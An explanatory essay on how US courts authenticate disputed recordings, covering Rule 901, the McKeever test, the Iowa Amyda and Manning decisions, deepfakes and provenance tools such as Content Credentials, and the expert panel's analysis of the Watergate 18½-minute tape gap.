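# How courts authenticate disputed recordings, and what provenance systems for AI content can learn from them

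## How courts accept a recording, and what provenance marks add

In the law of evidence, authentication means showing that an exhibit is what the party offering it says it is. Courts in the United States have done this with film and video for about a century, and with letters and signatures for much longer. In the last few years, AI tools have let almost anyone make a convincing fake recording, and companies have responded with systems that attach a history to a file or hide a mark inside it. These systems give information about a file's provenance, which is its history, including its origin and edits. This information can help a court, but it can also mislead one, as can its absence.

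Suppose a forty-second phone video appears to show a police officer beating a man on a pavement. The man's lawyer received it from an anonymous account, and nobody knows who filmed it. The man sues the officer and offers the video at trial, which makes him the proponent. The officer, who objects to it, is the opponent. If the video is fake and the judge admits it, the jury may hold the officer liable for something he did not do. If it is real and the judge excludes it, or the jury dismisses it, the man may have only his own word against that of the police.

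Rejecting a genuine recording can do as much harm as admitting a fake. In 2015 Feidin Santana filmed the South Carolina police officer Michael Slager shooting Walter Scott, a Black man, in the back. WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, recounts that Santana waited three days and released the footage just after Slager had filed a false report. The video contradicted Slager's account. He was arrested the same day and eventually sentenced to 20 years. Santana was there to say what he had filmed, but the man with the anonymous clip has no such witness.

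A federal appeals court faced a similar difficulty in a Pennsylvania case, *Florencio Vazquez v. City of Allentown* (Greenaway, 2017). Vazquez alleged that officers had pulled him off the front stairs of a business and beaten him with their fists for several minutes. He had video of the incident but called no witness who had made it or could identify the officers in it. The trial judge first admitted the video "with great hesitation", partly because the defence itself had handed it over before trial, but later excluded it. That left photographs of the injuries and excerpts from the officers' sworn pre-trial testimony, and the judge ruled for the officers without sending the case to the jury. The appeals court affirmed, in an opinion that does not bind later courts. Its ruling was not based on any suggestion that the video was forged. The trial judge added that the officers would have won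 even with the video in evidence, so its exclusion may not have decided the case.

People in a courtroom who relied only on their eyes and ears would probably make both errors. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier had 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, sort 28 images, videos, audio clips and text passages into authentic and AI-generated. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) reports that participants did slightly worse than chance overall. They were too ready to accept synthetic images and audio, and too ready to dismiss genuine video and text. Legal training gave no advantage, and participants felt most confident about the kind of media they judged worst. For the phone video, the main worry is the tendency to dismiss real footage. Isolated clips are easier to misjudge than exhibits at trial, though, because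 a trial also includes witnesses and other evidence, which the rules of authentication are mostly about.

### The threshold in Rule 901

In federal courts, Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires whoever offers an exhibit to produce evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that it is "what the proponent claims it is" (U.S. House of Representatives print, current to December 2024). This sufficiency standard is a low bar, met when a reasonable jury could find the item genuine. Capra, a law professor and the reporter, or chief drafter, for the committee that proposes changes to the rules, defends it in *Deepfakes Reach the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2024). He argues that letting in an inauthentic exhibit does little harm because a juror who finds it inauthentic will ignore it. He also acknowledges that deepfakes strain this argument, since it assumes that jurors can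 recognise the fake.

The phrase "what the proponent claims it is" makes the evidence required depend on the claim. The man's lawyer could easily prove that the file is a clip she received from an anonymous account in March, but that wouldn't help her client. She has to claim, and offer evidence, that the video shows this officer hitting this man on the night in question. The evidence in Vazquez fell short on the same point, because no testimony connected the three defendants with the figures on the screen.

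Rule 901(b) lists ten ways of meeting the test. They are "examples only", and the original drafters' notes, which the United States Code's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2011) reprints, explain that the list leaves room for the law to grow. Capra picks out five as the most useful for digital evidence, and the phone video shows how they work:

- **A witness with knowledge, 901(b)(1).** The witness need not have held the phone. A passer-by who saw the beating could testify that the video shows what she saw.
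- **Comparison with an authenticated specimen, 901(b)(3).** An expert or the jury could set the clip beside body-camera footage of the same street on the same night.
- **Distinctive characteristics, 901(b)(4).** This covers the contents of the clip together with all the circumstances: a shop sign, the rain, a badge number, an injury that a hospital photographed the next morning.
- **An opinion about a voice, 901(b)(5).** A colleague could recognise the officer speaking.
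- **A process or system that produces an accurate result, 901(b)(9).** The drafters had X-rays and computers in mind. The method suits a fixed security camera whose operator can explain it, and suits a missing phone rather badly.

A proponent can combine them. In *People v. Franzese* (2017), a New York case under that state's own law, the prosecution authenticated a YouTube video with a certificate from YouTube giving the posting date, a police officer who had watched it at about that time, and the defendant's own remarks about it in a phone call from jail. (Federal Rule 902 also lets a certificate replace a live witness for some digital records.)

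An unknown maker therefore makes a recording harder to authenticate but doesn't rule it out. Greenaway said Vazquez could have offered testimony from the officers that they were the people in the video, or testimony from whoever made it. Vazquez's lawyer had not subpoenaed the officers to appear at trial, and when they testified before trial, nobody had asked them to identify themselves in the still images. The stills also failed authentication because the lawyer's secretary, who had taken them from the video, never testified.

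### What the judge decides and what the jury decides

Under Rule 104(a), the judge decides whether evidence is admissible and may consider material that the jury could not hear, except privileged material. The rule's text gives no standard of proof. According to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* by Furman (2026), the federal judge who chairs the committee, the Supreme Court supplied one in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987). Under this preponderance standard, the judge must find the facts that admissibility depends on more likely than not. Rule 104(b) has a lighter test for exhibits that are relevant only if some further fact is true. Under *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), the judge need only conclude that a jury could reasonably find that fact more likely than not. The drafters' notes place authentication under Rule 104(b).

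Suppose the judge thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the phone video is genuine, but accepts that a sensible juror who believed the passer-by could put it at 60. The judge would exclude the video under the preponderance standard but admit it under the sufficiency standard. Raising the threshold from sufficiency to preponderance for every exhibit would therefore keep out more fakes, but also more genuine recordings.

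Because the jury makes the final decision on authenticity, the proponent must support the video with admissible evidence. Capra cites *United States v. Bonds*, in which an appeals court refused to treat records as authentic based on an inadmissible hearsay statement. Hearsay is, roughly, an out-of-court statement that a party offers as proof that the statement is true. A court would probably reject an unsigned email reading "I filmed this outside the bank" for the same reason. The judge can, however, admit the video on condition that the proponent provides proper proof later in the trial.

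All this concerns admissibility, which is whether the jury may consider an exhibit at all. How much the exhibit then counts is a separate question, called weight. The hearsay rule may still keep out an authenticated exhibit, as may Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude evidence that is unfairly prejudicial or confusing. If the video is admitted, Rule 104(e) preserves the officer's right to bring evidence against its credibility, so an odd shadow that was not enough to keep the video out may still persuade the jurors to disregard it.

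The committee wants to write the preponderance standard into Rule 104(a) and replace the test in 104(b) with a plainer relevance test. The public can comment until 15 February 2027 (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Louisiana, *Proposed Rules Amendments Published for Public Comment Until Feb. 15, 2027*, 2026). The new sentence in 104(a) would apply "unless otherwise provided", and Rule 901(a) has its own standard, so the standard for admitting the phone video would probably not change. The committee has also drafted but not adopted two other rules. Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability tests for experts to AI output offered without an expert, and Rule 901(c) would cover exhibits that an opponent can show may be deepfakes.

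One reason for waiting is that only 15 of 931 federal judges surveyed had faced a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026). The survey counts only what judges noticed, so it would miss a fake that fooled everyone. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules.

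### Custody and hashes

A chain of custody is the record of who held an item, when, and what they did to it. The drafters' notes treat it as a form of testimony under Rule 901(b)(1) and give narcotics as an example: a witness establishes that the drugs came from the accused, and the prosecution accounts for them until trial, including during laboratory analysis. One bag of powder looks much like another, so tying it to a person depends mostly on custody. A video's contents are more distinctive, but a stranger can alter it without leaving anything a juror would see. For the phone video, the record can start only when the file reached the lawyer's inbox. It can rule out tampering by the lawyer, her expert and the court staff, but not by the anonymous sender, who had the best opportunity to fake it.

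Lawyers and investigators often use hashes to strengthen the later part of the chain of custody. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces a 64-character code whatever the file's size, and changing a single bit of the file completely changes the code. With a sound method, it is practically impossible to produce two different files with the same code. So if the lawyer hashes the video when she receives it, and the file in court gives the same code a year later, the two files are identical.

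A matching hash doesn't show that a clip was genuine when it was first hashed, because a fabricated clip also matches its own hash. Nor does a mismatch prove that someone altered the events shown, since a messaging app that compresses a clip changes its hash but not those events. It matters how early the hashing happens. Capra describes a tool, Amber Authenticate, that runs on the recording device, computes hashes at intervals during filming, and stores them on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to rewrite. This closes the gap between filming and the first hash, but it doesn't help someone who receives a file from a stranger.

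### What the marks can and cannot answer

Content Credentials build on the hash. They are cryptographically signed provenance records attached to media under an industry standard called C2PA, which is also the name of the body that maintains it. C2PA (2025) describes each record as a set of assertions about the file, a claim connecting those assertions to a signer, and a digital signature over the whole. One required assertion lists actions such as "created" or "edited". Another binds the record to the file, so that any later change to the file invalidates the record. A checking tool tests whether the record is intact and whether the signer is associated with a list of trusted issuers. The user learns who vouches for this account of the file's history and whether the file has changed since it was signed, but not whether the account is true. C2PA states that credentials make no such judgment.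 The scheme is also voluntary, and the anonymous clip very likely has a missing credential, meaning that it has no provenance record, whatever the reason. The phone may never have made one, or an app may have removed it along the way.

A watermark is a signal hidden in the image, sound or video itself, often marking it as made by AI. The generating software shifts pixels or sound samples very slightly, in a pattern that people do not notice but a matching detector can find. Finding the mark helps show whether the content passed through a tool that adds it. A missing mark is little evidence that the content is genuine, because a forger can pick a tool that adds none. Even a positive result may need explaining. If the sender had used an AI tool to sharpen dark but genuine footage, the video might carry a mark that most people would take to mean "fake".

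Detectors are programs that estimate whether media is synthetic from traces in the media, without a record or planted signal to rely on. They therefore measure how closely a file resembles the fakes their makers already know about. Capra, drawing on *New York Times* tests from 2023, reports that the programs then available varied in accuracy and that none was right every time. He explains that the problem persists because forgers can train their own software against each new detector. Those tests are old, but the difficulty remains, and IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI itself warned in October 2026 that courts may have no reliable way to spot AI-made evidence.

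None of these tools shows that the event happened as depicted. Two actors can stage a beating in front of a camera that signs its footage, and the result will have a valid credential, no watermark and possibly a clean detector score. A genuine clip can start ten seconds after the first punch and so not show who threw it. Capra suggests that an electronic seal applied at the moment of recording appears to rebut a deepfake claim. The seal is evidence that nobody altered the file afterwards, but courts still need witnesses and cross-examination to establish whether the event was staged or the clip left something out.

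### The liar's dividend and capture

Convincing fakes also make it easier for people to call true evidence fake, an advantage that *Deep Fakes* (2019), by the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, named the liar's dividend. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) summarises guidance that treats this as a separate danger from fabricated evidence. The guidance tells judges neither to accept a claim of fakery merely because the technology exists nor to dismiss it without consideration.

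In the phone video case, the officer only needs jurors to doubt that the clip is real, and provenance marks may help him. Capra reports a worry among commentators that jurors will start to expect sophisticated technical proof that a video is real. If police footage routinely arrives with a credential, a bystander's clip without one may start to look defective, even though the bystander did nothing wrong. Capra also mentions the fear that general scepticism will undermine authentic videos, and says it is "a mystery" how an evidence rule could deal with that.

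The officer's employer may have more influence over these signals than he does. Capture is an authority's use of its control over signing, checking or labelling to protect its own interests. A police force might sign its own footage without recording an edit, or a government might decide whose certificates a checking tool accepts. The signer's identity matters because, by C2PA's own account, a file with gaps in its history can still be trusted on the strength of whoever signed the latest record. Vazquez's case involved no capture, and the court applied an ordinary rule. But the people best placed to identify the officers in his video were the officers he was suing, and a provenance system that made bystanders depend on the authorities' signatures would put many more people in his position. The question for the cases is whether those in power could use provenance signals to discredit true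 recordings, and which of the courts' safeguards would stop them.

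## Recordings with and without a chain of custody: McKeever and Amyda

No witness can say how the anonymous clip of the police beating was made, and its custody record starts only when it reaches the lawyer's inbox. A court would almost certainly have excluded it under the test that a federal trial judge in Manhattan set out in *United States v. McKeever* (1958). In October 2026 the Iowa Supreme Court upheld a conviction that rested partly on a video with much the same gaps. Most of this change came well before AI, as courts decided that a gap in a recording's history matters less when other evidence ties the recording to the event.

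### The seven parts of the McKeever test

McKeever was an extortion trial. The defence had a tape of a conversation with one of the government's witnesses and wanted to use it against him, so the judge had to settle what a party must show before a court will accept a sound recording. Tape was easy to doctor. Anyone with a razor blade and some adhesive tape could cut out a phrase and rejoin the ends, and a listener might hear nothing wrong. The judge listed seven things for the proponent to establish, each of which answers a particular worry:

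1. The device was capable of recording the conversation. A weak microphone or a faulty machine drops words, and losing a "not" reverses a sentence.
2. The operator was competent. A careless one could run the tape at the wrong speed or record over part of it.
3. The recording is authentic and correct. This guards against a party passing off some other conversation, or a garbled version, as the one in dispute. It comes close to restating the conclusion that the rest of the list should support.
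4. Nobody has changed the recording, added to it or deleted from it. The worry here is the razor blade.
5. The proponent can show how the recording was preserved. Otherwise someone may have had the chance to swap or edit the reel before trial.
6. The proponent has identified the speakers. Voices are easy to confuse, and jurors might hold one man responsible for another's words.
7. The people recorded spoke voluntarily and in good faith, without inducement. A threat, a bribe or a script can produce a perfectly accurate recording of words that the speaker did not mean.

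Most of the requirements depend on finding someone who was present for the recording or looked after the tape. The man suing over the beating could perhaps identify the people in the video, but he could meet few of the other conditions. The final requirement concerns the event rather than the tape, and it is the only one that bears on whether the scene was staged. A working machine, a careful operator and a sealed reel do nothing to prevent staging.

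An appeals court reversed the McKeever judgment in 1959 on other grounds, but the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Iowa and six other states, still adopted McKeever's seven-part list in *United States v. McMillan* (1974). Rule 901 took effect the following year, and its low threshold and open list of examples fit poorly with a fixed set of seven conditions. In *United States v. Fuentes* (1977), the Second Circuit, which hears appeals from Manhattan, said that it had never adopted a rigid standard for tapes. It still required clear and convincing proof that they were accurate, a higher standard than preponderance. The Eighth Circuit itself came to treat the seven conditions as guidance for judges to apply in light of the circumstances, as it did in *United States v. Oslund* (2006).

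Iowa's own courts never adopted the list. In *State v. Talley* (2024), the defendant argued that the McMillan test should govern an altered recording. The state's Court of Appeals replied that Iowa had declined to adopt the test as far back as 1978. Iowa judges ask whether a recording is accurate and trustworthy, and the court quoted an earlier remark that "the foundational bar is low". Once courts treated the list as guidance, an opponent could still object to a missing operator or a gap in storage, but such a flaw no longer decided the matter alone.

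### Cameras with no eyewitness

Courts first treated photographs and film as illustrations of what a witness had seen. Welty (2026), in *Authentication and Admissibility of Digital Evidence*, gives the example of a private investigator who filmed a client's spouse dining with a lover. The investigator can testify that he was there and that the video matches what he saw. The jury relies on his memory and honesty, and the quality of his camera hardly matters.

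That method fails when nobody saw the event. In *United States v. Taylor* (1976), bank robbers had shut everyone in the vault before the camera took its pictures, so no employee could say that the photographs matched what had happened outside. The government instead called witnesses who explained how the camera was loaded and triggered, who removed the film after the robbery and how the laboratory developed it. The appeals court accepted this. Under this reasoning, which lawyers call the "silent witness" theory, the recording itself is the evidence of what happened, and the proponent has to prove that a reliable process produced it. In the federal rules, the theory usually falls under Rule 901(b)(9), on processes and systems.

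The theory works only if the proponent can prove the right process, as an Iowa case about a fight outside a convenience store shows. According to Justia's *Iowa Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*, Terence Manning punched and kicked his girlfriend's mother's fiancé in the parking lot, breaking bones in his face and knocking out teeth. An officer watched the store's surveillance footage on a monitor while his body camera recorded it. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the store then sent the detective the wrong time stamps for the original, and he noticed too late to get the correct footage, so only the body camera's recording of the monitor remained.

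The trial judge admitted the video under the silent witness doctrine. The Iowa Court of Appeals reversed the conviction in an opinion by Chief Judge Tabor (2025), holding that the error in admitting the video had affected the result. Manning's lawyer had pointed out that somebody else was running the playback, zooming in and switching between screens, so the officer could not describe what was being done to the picture. The officer could vouch for his own body camera, but the store's system was what mattered, and he knew little about it.

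The Iowa Supreme Court reinstated the conviction in October 2025. It agreed that the officer's testimony was not enough to authenticate the video, but held that the victim had authenticated it when he testified later in the trial. His testimony covered the footage only up to the second time he was knocked to the ground, presumably because he could not speak for what came after. The court therefore relied on the older method, testimony from someone who was there, and treated the video as authenticated only as far as his knowledge went.

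### Certificates in place of technicians

Parties used to have to bring a technician to court to prove a process, often to say things that nobody disputed. Rules 902(13) and 902(14), in force since December 2017, let a qualified person certify the process in writing instead. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic process or system generates. The engineer who maintains a shop's cameras could certify how they record, where the time stamps come from and how the system exported the clip. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, a storage medium or a file. A forensic examiner could certify that she hashed the source and the copy and that the hashes matched.

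The certificate must contain information that would have been enough to authenticate the record if the person had testified. The proponent must give the other side reasonable written notice before trial and let them inspect the record and the certificate, so that they have a fair chance to object. An opponent who doubts the shop's clock can hire an expert or ask the judge to make the engineer appear.

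According to the drafters' notes, certifying a spreadsheet shows only that it came from the computer, and the opponent can still argue that the information in it is unreliable. The opponent can also still object based on hearsay, relevance or a criminal defendant's right to confront witnesses. In the phone video case, an examiner could certify a hash match from the lawyer's inbox onwards, but nothing about the file before that. A certificate under Rule 902(13) could probably authenticate the output of a tool that checks Content Credentials too. It could show that the tool reported a valid signature on the file, but the opponent could still dispute whether the signer had told the truth.

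Courts have not always kept authenticity separate from reliability. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*'s online edition, describes two certificates that judges found inadequate. One accompanied spreadsheets of encrypted messages in a New York prosecution, and the judge said it did nothing to establish where the information came from or whether it was reliable. The other accompanied data on the movements of a UPS truck in Mississippi, and the judge objected that it did not address the system's accuracy. The essay argues that such rulings bring reliability into authentication, which should only have to meet the low sufficiency standard. The wording of the rules encourages this, though, since both Rule 901(b)(9) and Rule 902(13) refer to a process or system that produces "an accurate result".

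The essay also suggests that proof of a process is less common than its place in the rules implies. Its survey found only 19 federal opinions between January 2020 and April 2026 that discussed authentication under Rule 901(b)(9), and the proponent had relied on that rule in just two. Thirteen mentioned testimony from a witness with knowledge. The count leaves out certificates that went unchallenged, which may be most of them, but it fits what happened in Manning's case. When a dispute arises, courts tend to look for a person who knows something about the event.

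### State v. Amyda

In Max Amyda's case, reported in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026), there was no eyewitness and no one could describe how the recording was made. A woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the abuser's hand, and she identified the man as Amyda. Police never recovered the device that made the video and could not establish the file's digital history. The State charged Amyda with third-degree sexual abuse.

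Before trial he asked the judge to exclude the video. He argued that the prosecution needed either someone who had witnessed the events or someone who could explain how the recording was made, which would limit proponents to the eyewitness method and the silent witness method. The woman had been asleep, so she could not compare the video with a memory of the abuse, and without the device nobody could explain how the recording was made. The trial judge admitted the video anyway, the jury convicted, and the Court of Appeals affirmed.

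The Iowa Supreme Court heard argument on 9 September 2026 and affirmed on 9 October. Justice Mansfield wrote for a unanimous court, according to the appellate blog On Brief. The court held that circumstantial evidence, including a recording's distinctive characteristics and the circumstances around it, can authenticate the recording under Iowa's Rule 5.901. That rule has the same sufficiency standard as the federal rule. Her detailed account of the room, her body, her clothing and his hand was enough for a jury to find that the video showed what the prosecution claimed. The State did not have to call a witness who had seen the abuse or operated the camera.

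The prosecution could have met very little of the McKeever list. It could identify the people shown, but it could not name the device or the operator, show how the file had been kept, or prove directly that the file had not been edited. Vazquez had roughly the same gaps in the Allentown case, but he called nobody to identify the people on the screen, whereas the woman in Iowa identified them herself.

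### The best-evidence rule

Amyda's other objection relied on the best-evidence rule, which requires the original when a party wants to prove the content of a writing, recording or photograph. Despite its name, the rule doesn't require parties to bring the strongest evidence they have. It developed when clerks copied documents by hand and made mistakes, or when a party might prefer to describe a contract instead of showing it.

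The modern rules contain broad exceptions. Under Rule 1003 and its Iowa counterpart, Rule 5.1003, a duplicate is as admissible as the original unless someone raises a genuine question about the original's authenticity or the circumstances make it unfair to use the copy. Under Rule 1004, if the original is lost, a party may prove its content by other means unless that party lost or destroyed it in bad faith. The Iowa Supreme Court reasoned similarly in Manning's case, concluding that the trial judge could accept the body-camera copy because the parties did not seriously dispute what the store's footage had shown and the State had adequately explained why the original was gone.

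Amyda argued that the video was a copy and that deepfakes put the authenticity of any copy in question. His lawyer cited widely publicised deepfakes but, as Brown reports, offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video. The court acknowledged that the risk from convincing fabrications was growing, but held that speculation did not raise a genuine question about authenticity. Under a contrary ruling, the same objection would have worked against every digital copy. The court thus left the opponent to offer something specific, a step that draft federal Rule 901(c) would spell out for deepfake objections. Even a genuine question might not have kept the video out, because the State could still have argued that it could not obtain the original.

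The decision binds only Iowa's courts. It also leaves open how much evidence would have been enough, because Amyda offered none.

### Can a familiar room prove a recording is real?

The Iowa approach lets courts admit recordings whose makers are unknown, hostile or unable to testify. If a proponent always had to produce the camera operator, a man who filmed his own crime could weaken the case against him by throwing away the phone. A bystander who feared the police could not protect herself without making her footage useless as evidence, and much footage from conflict zones would be excluded because the person who filmed it had fled or died.

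The woman's testimony shows that the video looks like her room and her body, but a good imitation would look like them too. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95 per cent of genuine recordings would match a witness's detailed description. If only 2 per cent of fakes could match it, because forgers rarely reproduce a specific bedroom and a specific tattoo, a match would be about 47 times as likely with a genuine recording as with a fake. If a forger with a few photographs could get the details right 60 per cent of the time, the ratio would fall to about 1.6, and the match would be of little use to a juror. Image and video generators have made it easier to copy the details that courts have long relied on, so a match is now weaker evidence that a recording is genuine.

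The same applies to simpler exhibits, such as screenshots of text messages. Courts assess them under the same Iowa rule, and Hruska (2026) observes in the *Drake Law Review* that the rule's burden on the proponent is not high. A recipient may recognise the other person's name, photograph and turns of phrase, but a forger could quickly reproduce all of these.

Some details are harder to copy than others, however. A forger could reproduce a bedroom that appears in holiday posts more easily than a scar that nobody has photographed. A court can therefore ask who had access to the images that a forger would have needed. In a case like Amyda's, the forger would have needed pictures of the woman's room and body and of the man's hand, and probably a motive to harm one or both of them. Few strangers would have both the pictures and the motive, but a former partner might. The woman's honesty doesn't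 show that the recording is genuine, because an honest person could also recognise her room in a fake, and here she had no waking memory to check the recording against.

Defenders of the low threshold reply that the opponent can still bring specific evidence of fabrication to the judge and, if the video is admitted, to the jury. A defendant could show that he got the tattoo a year after the supposed date, that the bedroom had different curtains that month, or that he was in another city. He could produce the photograph someone used to generate the scene, or call an expert who found signs of editing. Most of this evidence requires no special software, and a defendant usually knows his own hands and movements better than anyone else. Even if the judge admits the video, the prosecution must still prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

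This reply is strongest when the defendant has evidence to offer. Without the device, the State had difficulty proving the video's history, but a falsely accused man would also have difficulty proving that the video was fake. Expert analysis may not help him. Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) reports that Hany Farid, a professor who builds detection tools, says deepfakes now evade tools he created. The study by Wang, Cerrone and Sevier suggests that courts can't rely on jurors to catch what an expert misses. A man with no alibi, facing a careful fake set in a private room, might have no specific evidence to offer even though he was telling the truth.

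Going back to McKeever would protect the defendant, but it would exclude the woman's video even if it was genuine, along with most recordings that victims receive from people they cannot identify. A more limited remedy would make specific evidence easier to find. A defendant needs the earliest surviving copy of the file, the messages it was sent in, and money for an expert if he cannot afford one. He also needs a judge who will require a closer look at the video on a modest showing, such as one detail that doesn't fit the date.

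## The gap in the Watergate tape

Police in Amyda's case never found the device that made the video. In the earlier Watergate dispute, the court had both the original tape and the machine that had probably erased part of it. But both came from the White House, and President Richard Nixon was under suspicion, so the judge could not settle the matter by asking the White House what had happened.

On 17 June 1972 police caught five burglars in the Washington offices of the Democratic National Committee, in the Watergate complex, and investigators soon linked them to Nixon's re-election committee. Three days later Nixon met his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, from 11.26 a.m. to 12.45 p.m., according to the White House's *President Richard Nixon's Daily Diary* (1972). A hidden system run by the Secret Service recorded the meeting. When a former aide disclosed the system in July 1973, the special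 prosecutor, Archibald Cox, subpoenaed nine recordings, including this one.

On 21 November 1973, White House lawyer Fred Buzhardt told federal judge John Sirica that a buzz covered 18½ minutes of the tape. The meeting dealt with several subjects, but the buzz covered only the part about Watergate, according to Denny's *Proposed Outline for Use in Questioning Richard Nixon* (1975), a memo for the prosecutors. Haldeman's notes show that this part included the break-in and a public relations "counterattack".

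### Custody and the White House's explanations

The Secret Service kept the tapes until 18 July 1973. Its agents noted withdrawals on whatever was handy, including pieces of paper bag, though Denny found no evidence that any withdrawal went unrecorded. John Bennett, a White House aide, then took over and kept fuller notes. On 29 September another aide, Stephen Bull, took the tape to the presidential retreat at Camp David and gave it to Rose Mary Woods, Nixon's secretary, who was typing up the subpoenaed conversations. She kept it until 13 November, when Bennett took it to the National Security Agency for copying. The gap was discovered the next afternoon.

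On 8 November, before the court knew of any gap, Woods testified about how carefully she handled the tapes. TIME's *The Secretary and the Tapes Tangle* quotes her as saying, "I don't think I'm so stupid as to erase what's on a tape." Later that month she told the court that she had made "a terrible mistake" on 1 October. She said the telephone rang while she was playing the tape, she pressed the record button by accident, and she must have kept her foot on the pedal as she talked. But she estimated that the call lasted about five minutes and refused to take responsibility for the rest of the buzz. She said Nixon told her the day it happened that no harm was done, because the subpoena did not cover that conversation.

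In the judge's chambers on 21 November, Buzhardt said that the erasure did not look accidental, but five days later he raised the possibility that Woods had caused it. Woods did not know about the first statement when she testified, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). Buzhardt and a National Security Agency technician then produced a similar two-toned hum by pressing the recorder's start and record buttons together near a lit desk lamp, according to History News Network. In December Alexander Haig, Haldeman's successor, testified that government lawyers had wondered whether "some sinister force" was responsible. The Harvard Crimson's *The Devil Did It* (1973) mocked the remark.

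### A panel that both sides chose

Sirica asked the special prosecutor and the President's lawyers to jointly nominate six outside experts, according to Acoustics Today (2015). The Audio Engineering Society's *"Watergate" and Forensic Audio Engineering* describes the panel's task as checking whether several White House tapes were original and intact, finding out how the erasure had occurred, and determining whether the lost sound could be recovered. The panel first met on 17 November, four days before Buzhardt announced the gap in court, so Sirica did not have to find experts during the argument about Woods.

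Richard Bolt, the panel's spokesman, was chairman of the acoustics firm Bolt Beranek and Newman. The other members were Franklin Cooper of Haskins Laboratories, James Flanagan of Bell Laboratories, Thomas Stockham of the University of Utah, Mark Weiss of the Federal Scientific Corporation and John G. McKnight, an audio engineer from California. Court letters in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Nixon* (1974) show that the federal courts paid the panel, and that the judge's office sent its final invoices to both the special prosecutor and the White House for approval. Six armed marshals took the tape to New York by train in a steel box meant to shield it from magnetic fields. They also took Woods's recorder, desk lamp and typewriter.

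Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which took effect in 1975, now sets out a similar procedure. A judge may ask the parties to nominate experts, and may appoint experts the parties agree on or others the judge chooses. The expert must report any findings to both sides, who may question the expert before trial and cross-examine at trial. Public funds cover the expert's fee in criminal cases, while in most civil cases the parties share the cost as the judge directs. The parties can still call their own experts, subject to the usual tests of reliability.

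The main advantage of a court-appointed expert is that neither side can easily dismiss them as the other's hired witness. At the end of the panel's testimony, James St. Clair, Nixon's new lead lawyer, said he would talk to his own experts. "I thought we were your experts," Bolt replied, according to TIME's *A Telltale Tape Deepens Nixon's Dilemma*. However, jurors may accept a court's expert too readily, and a shared mistake may go unchallenged. Requiring six specialists to agree gave some protection against this.

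### How the panel read the tape

The panel first examined the physical tape. It measured 1,814.5 feet, normal for a reel sold as 1,800 feet, and the experts found no splices and no sign that it was a copy. These findings weakened the early theory of a government tapes expert whom TIME had consulted. He or she took clicks in the buzz as a sign that somebody had cut and rejoined the tape, and suspected that the court had received a copy.

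The experts then rubbed a fluid containing magnetic particles over the tape. The particles settled along the magnetic patterns, making the patterns visible to the naked eye and possible to photograph. The patterns could show what the machine had done as well as what it had recorded.

On a Uher 5000, the model Woods used, the tape passes an erase head, which removes the old sound, and then a record head 28.6 millimetres further on, which records the new sound. The record head leaves a mark when recording starts, and the erase head leaves a distinctive pattern of four small lines when recording stops. Stockham showed the court that the record button stays locked down until someone pushes another button. Lifting a foot from the pedal stops the tape but doesn't leave the four lines.

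Woods's accident should therefore have left one starting mark and one stopping mark. Inside the buzz, the panel found five stopping marks, each with a starting mark before it, and four more starting marks with no clear matching stopping mark. Nobody can start recording twice without stopping in between, so the experts thought that later, slightly overlapping erasures had removed the missing stopping marks. Their diagram also showed clicks within the buzz where the machine had started or stopped. They concluded that someone had erased the section in at least five and perhaps as many as nine segments, working the buttons by hand for each one.

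The buzz had a basic frequency of 60 cycles per second, the frequency of American mains electricity, with up to forty higher tones at multiples of 60. Weiss testified that the panel could not produce anything like it with the lamp and typewriter. The cause was a defective part in Woods's recorder called a bridge rectifier, which converts alternating current from the wall into direct current. The experts could reproduce the buzz with the faulty part but not after replacing it. They wrote only that this recorder "probably" made the whole gap, because another Uher could conceivably have had the same defect.

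The panel also found three places that the erase head had missed, each holding less than a second of speech-like sound. From these, it inferred that the rest of the erased section had probably contained speech too. Three samples are not many, but speech is what one would expect on a tape of a meeting. The experts knew of no way to recover the words.

Each method had weaknesses, so the panel required their results to agree. The marks ruled out a single long accident, and the hum linked the marks to a particular machine. Neither test depended on statements by Woods, Bull or Nixon.

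### The faulty part

The defective rectifier also gave Nixon's defenders a rival explanation. If it cut out and recovered during recording, the current to the heads would have stopped and started, so one press of the record button might have left several segments on the tape. *The 18½ Minute Gap in Watergate Recording*, an American Spectator article by a former member of Nixon's defence team, sets out the theory that the recorder caused the gap.

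The panel did not accept that a failing rectifier had caused the gap. According to the summary in *Tuesday June 4, 1974* (1974), a digest of that day's news, the panel's final report called hand operation "the only completely plausible explanation", meaning that somebody had pushed the keys of a "normally operated" recorder at least five times. A power fault could explain a changing hum, but it would also have to produce something like the mark of a released button five times. The overlaps suggest that the tape moved back a little between erasures, which a failing rectifier would not cause.

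However, the panel made the theory harder to test by replacing the part, because anyone who later wanted to check the original fault had to use the altered recorder. Decades later, a committee of audio specialists met at the National Archives and supported the 1974 conclusions, but it relied on discussion and the panel's report. Hand operation fits much more of the evidence than a fault in the recorder does.

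### What the panel could not settle

None of the experts would call the erasure deliberate. St. Clair objected when a prosecutor pressed them to say so, and Bolt went furthest, saying that any accident "was an accident that was repeated five times". Sirica found "a distinct possibility of unlawful conduct" and sent the matter to a grand jury.

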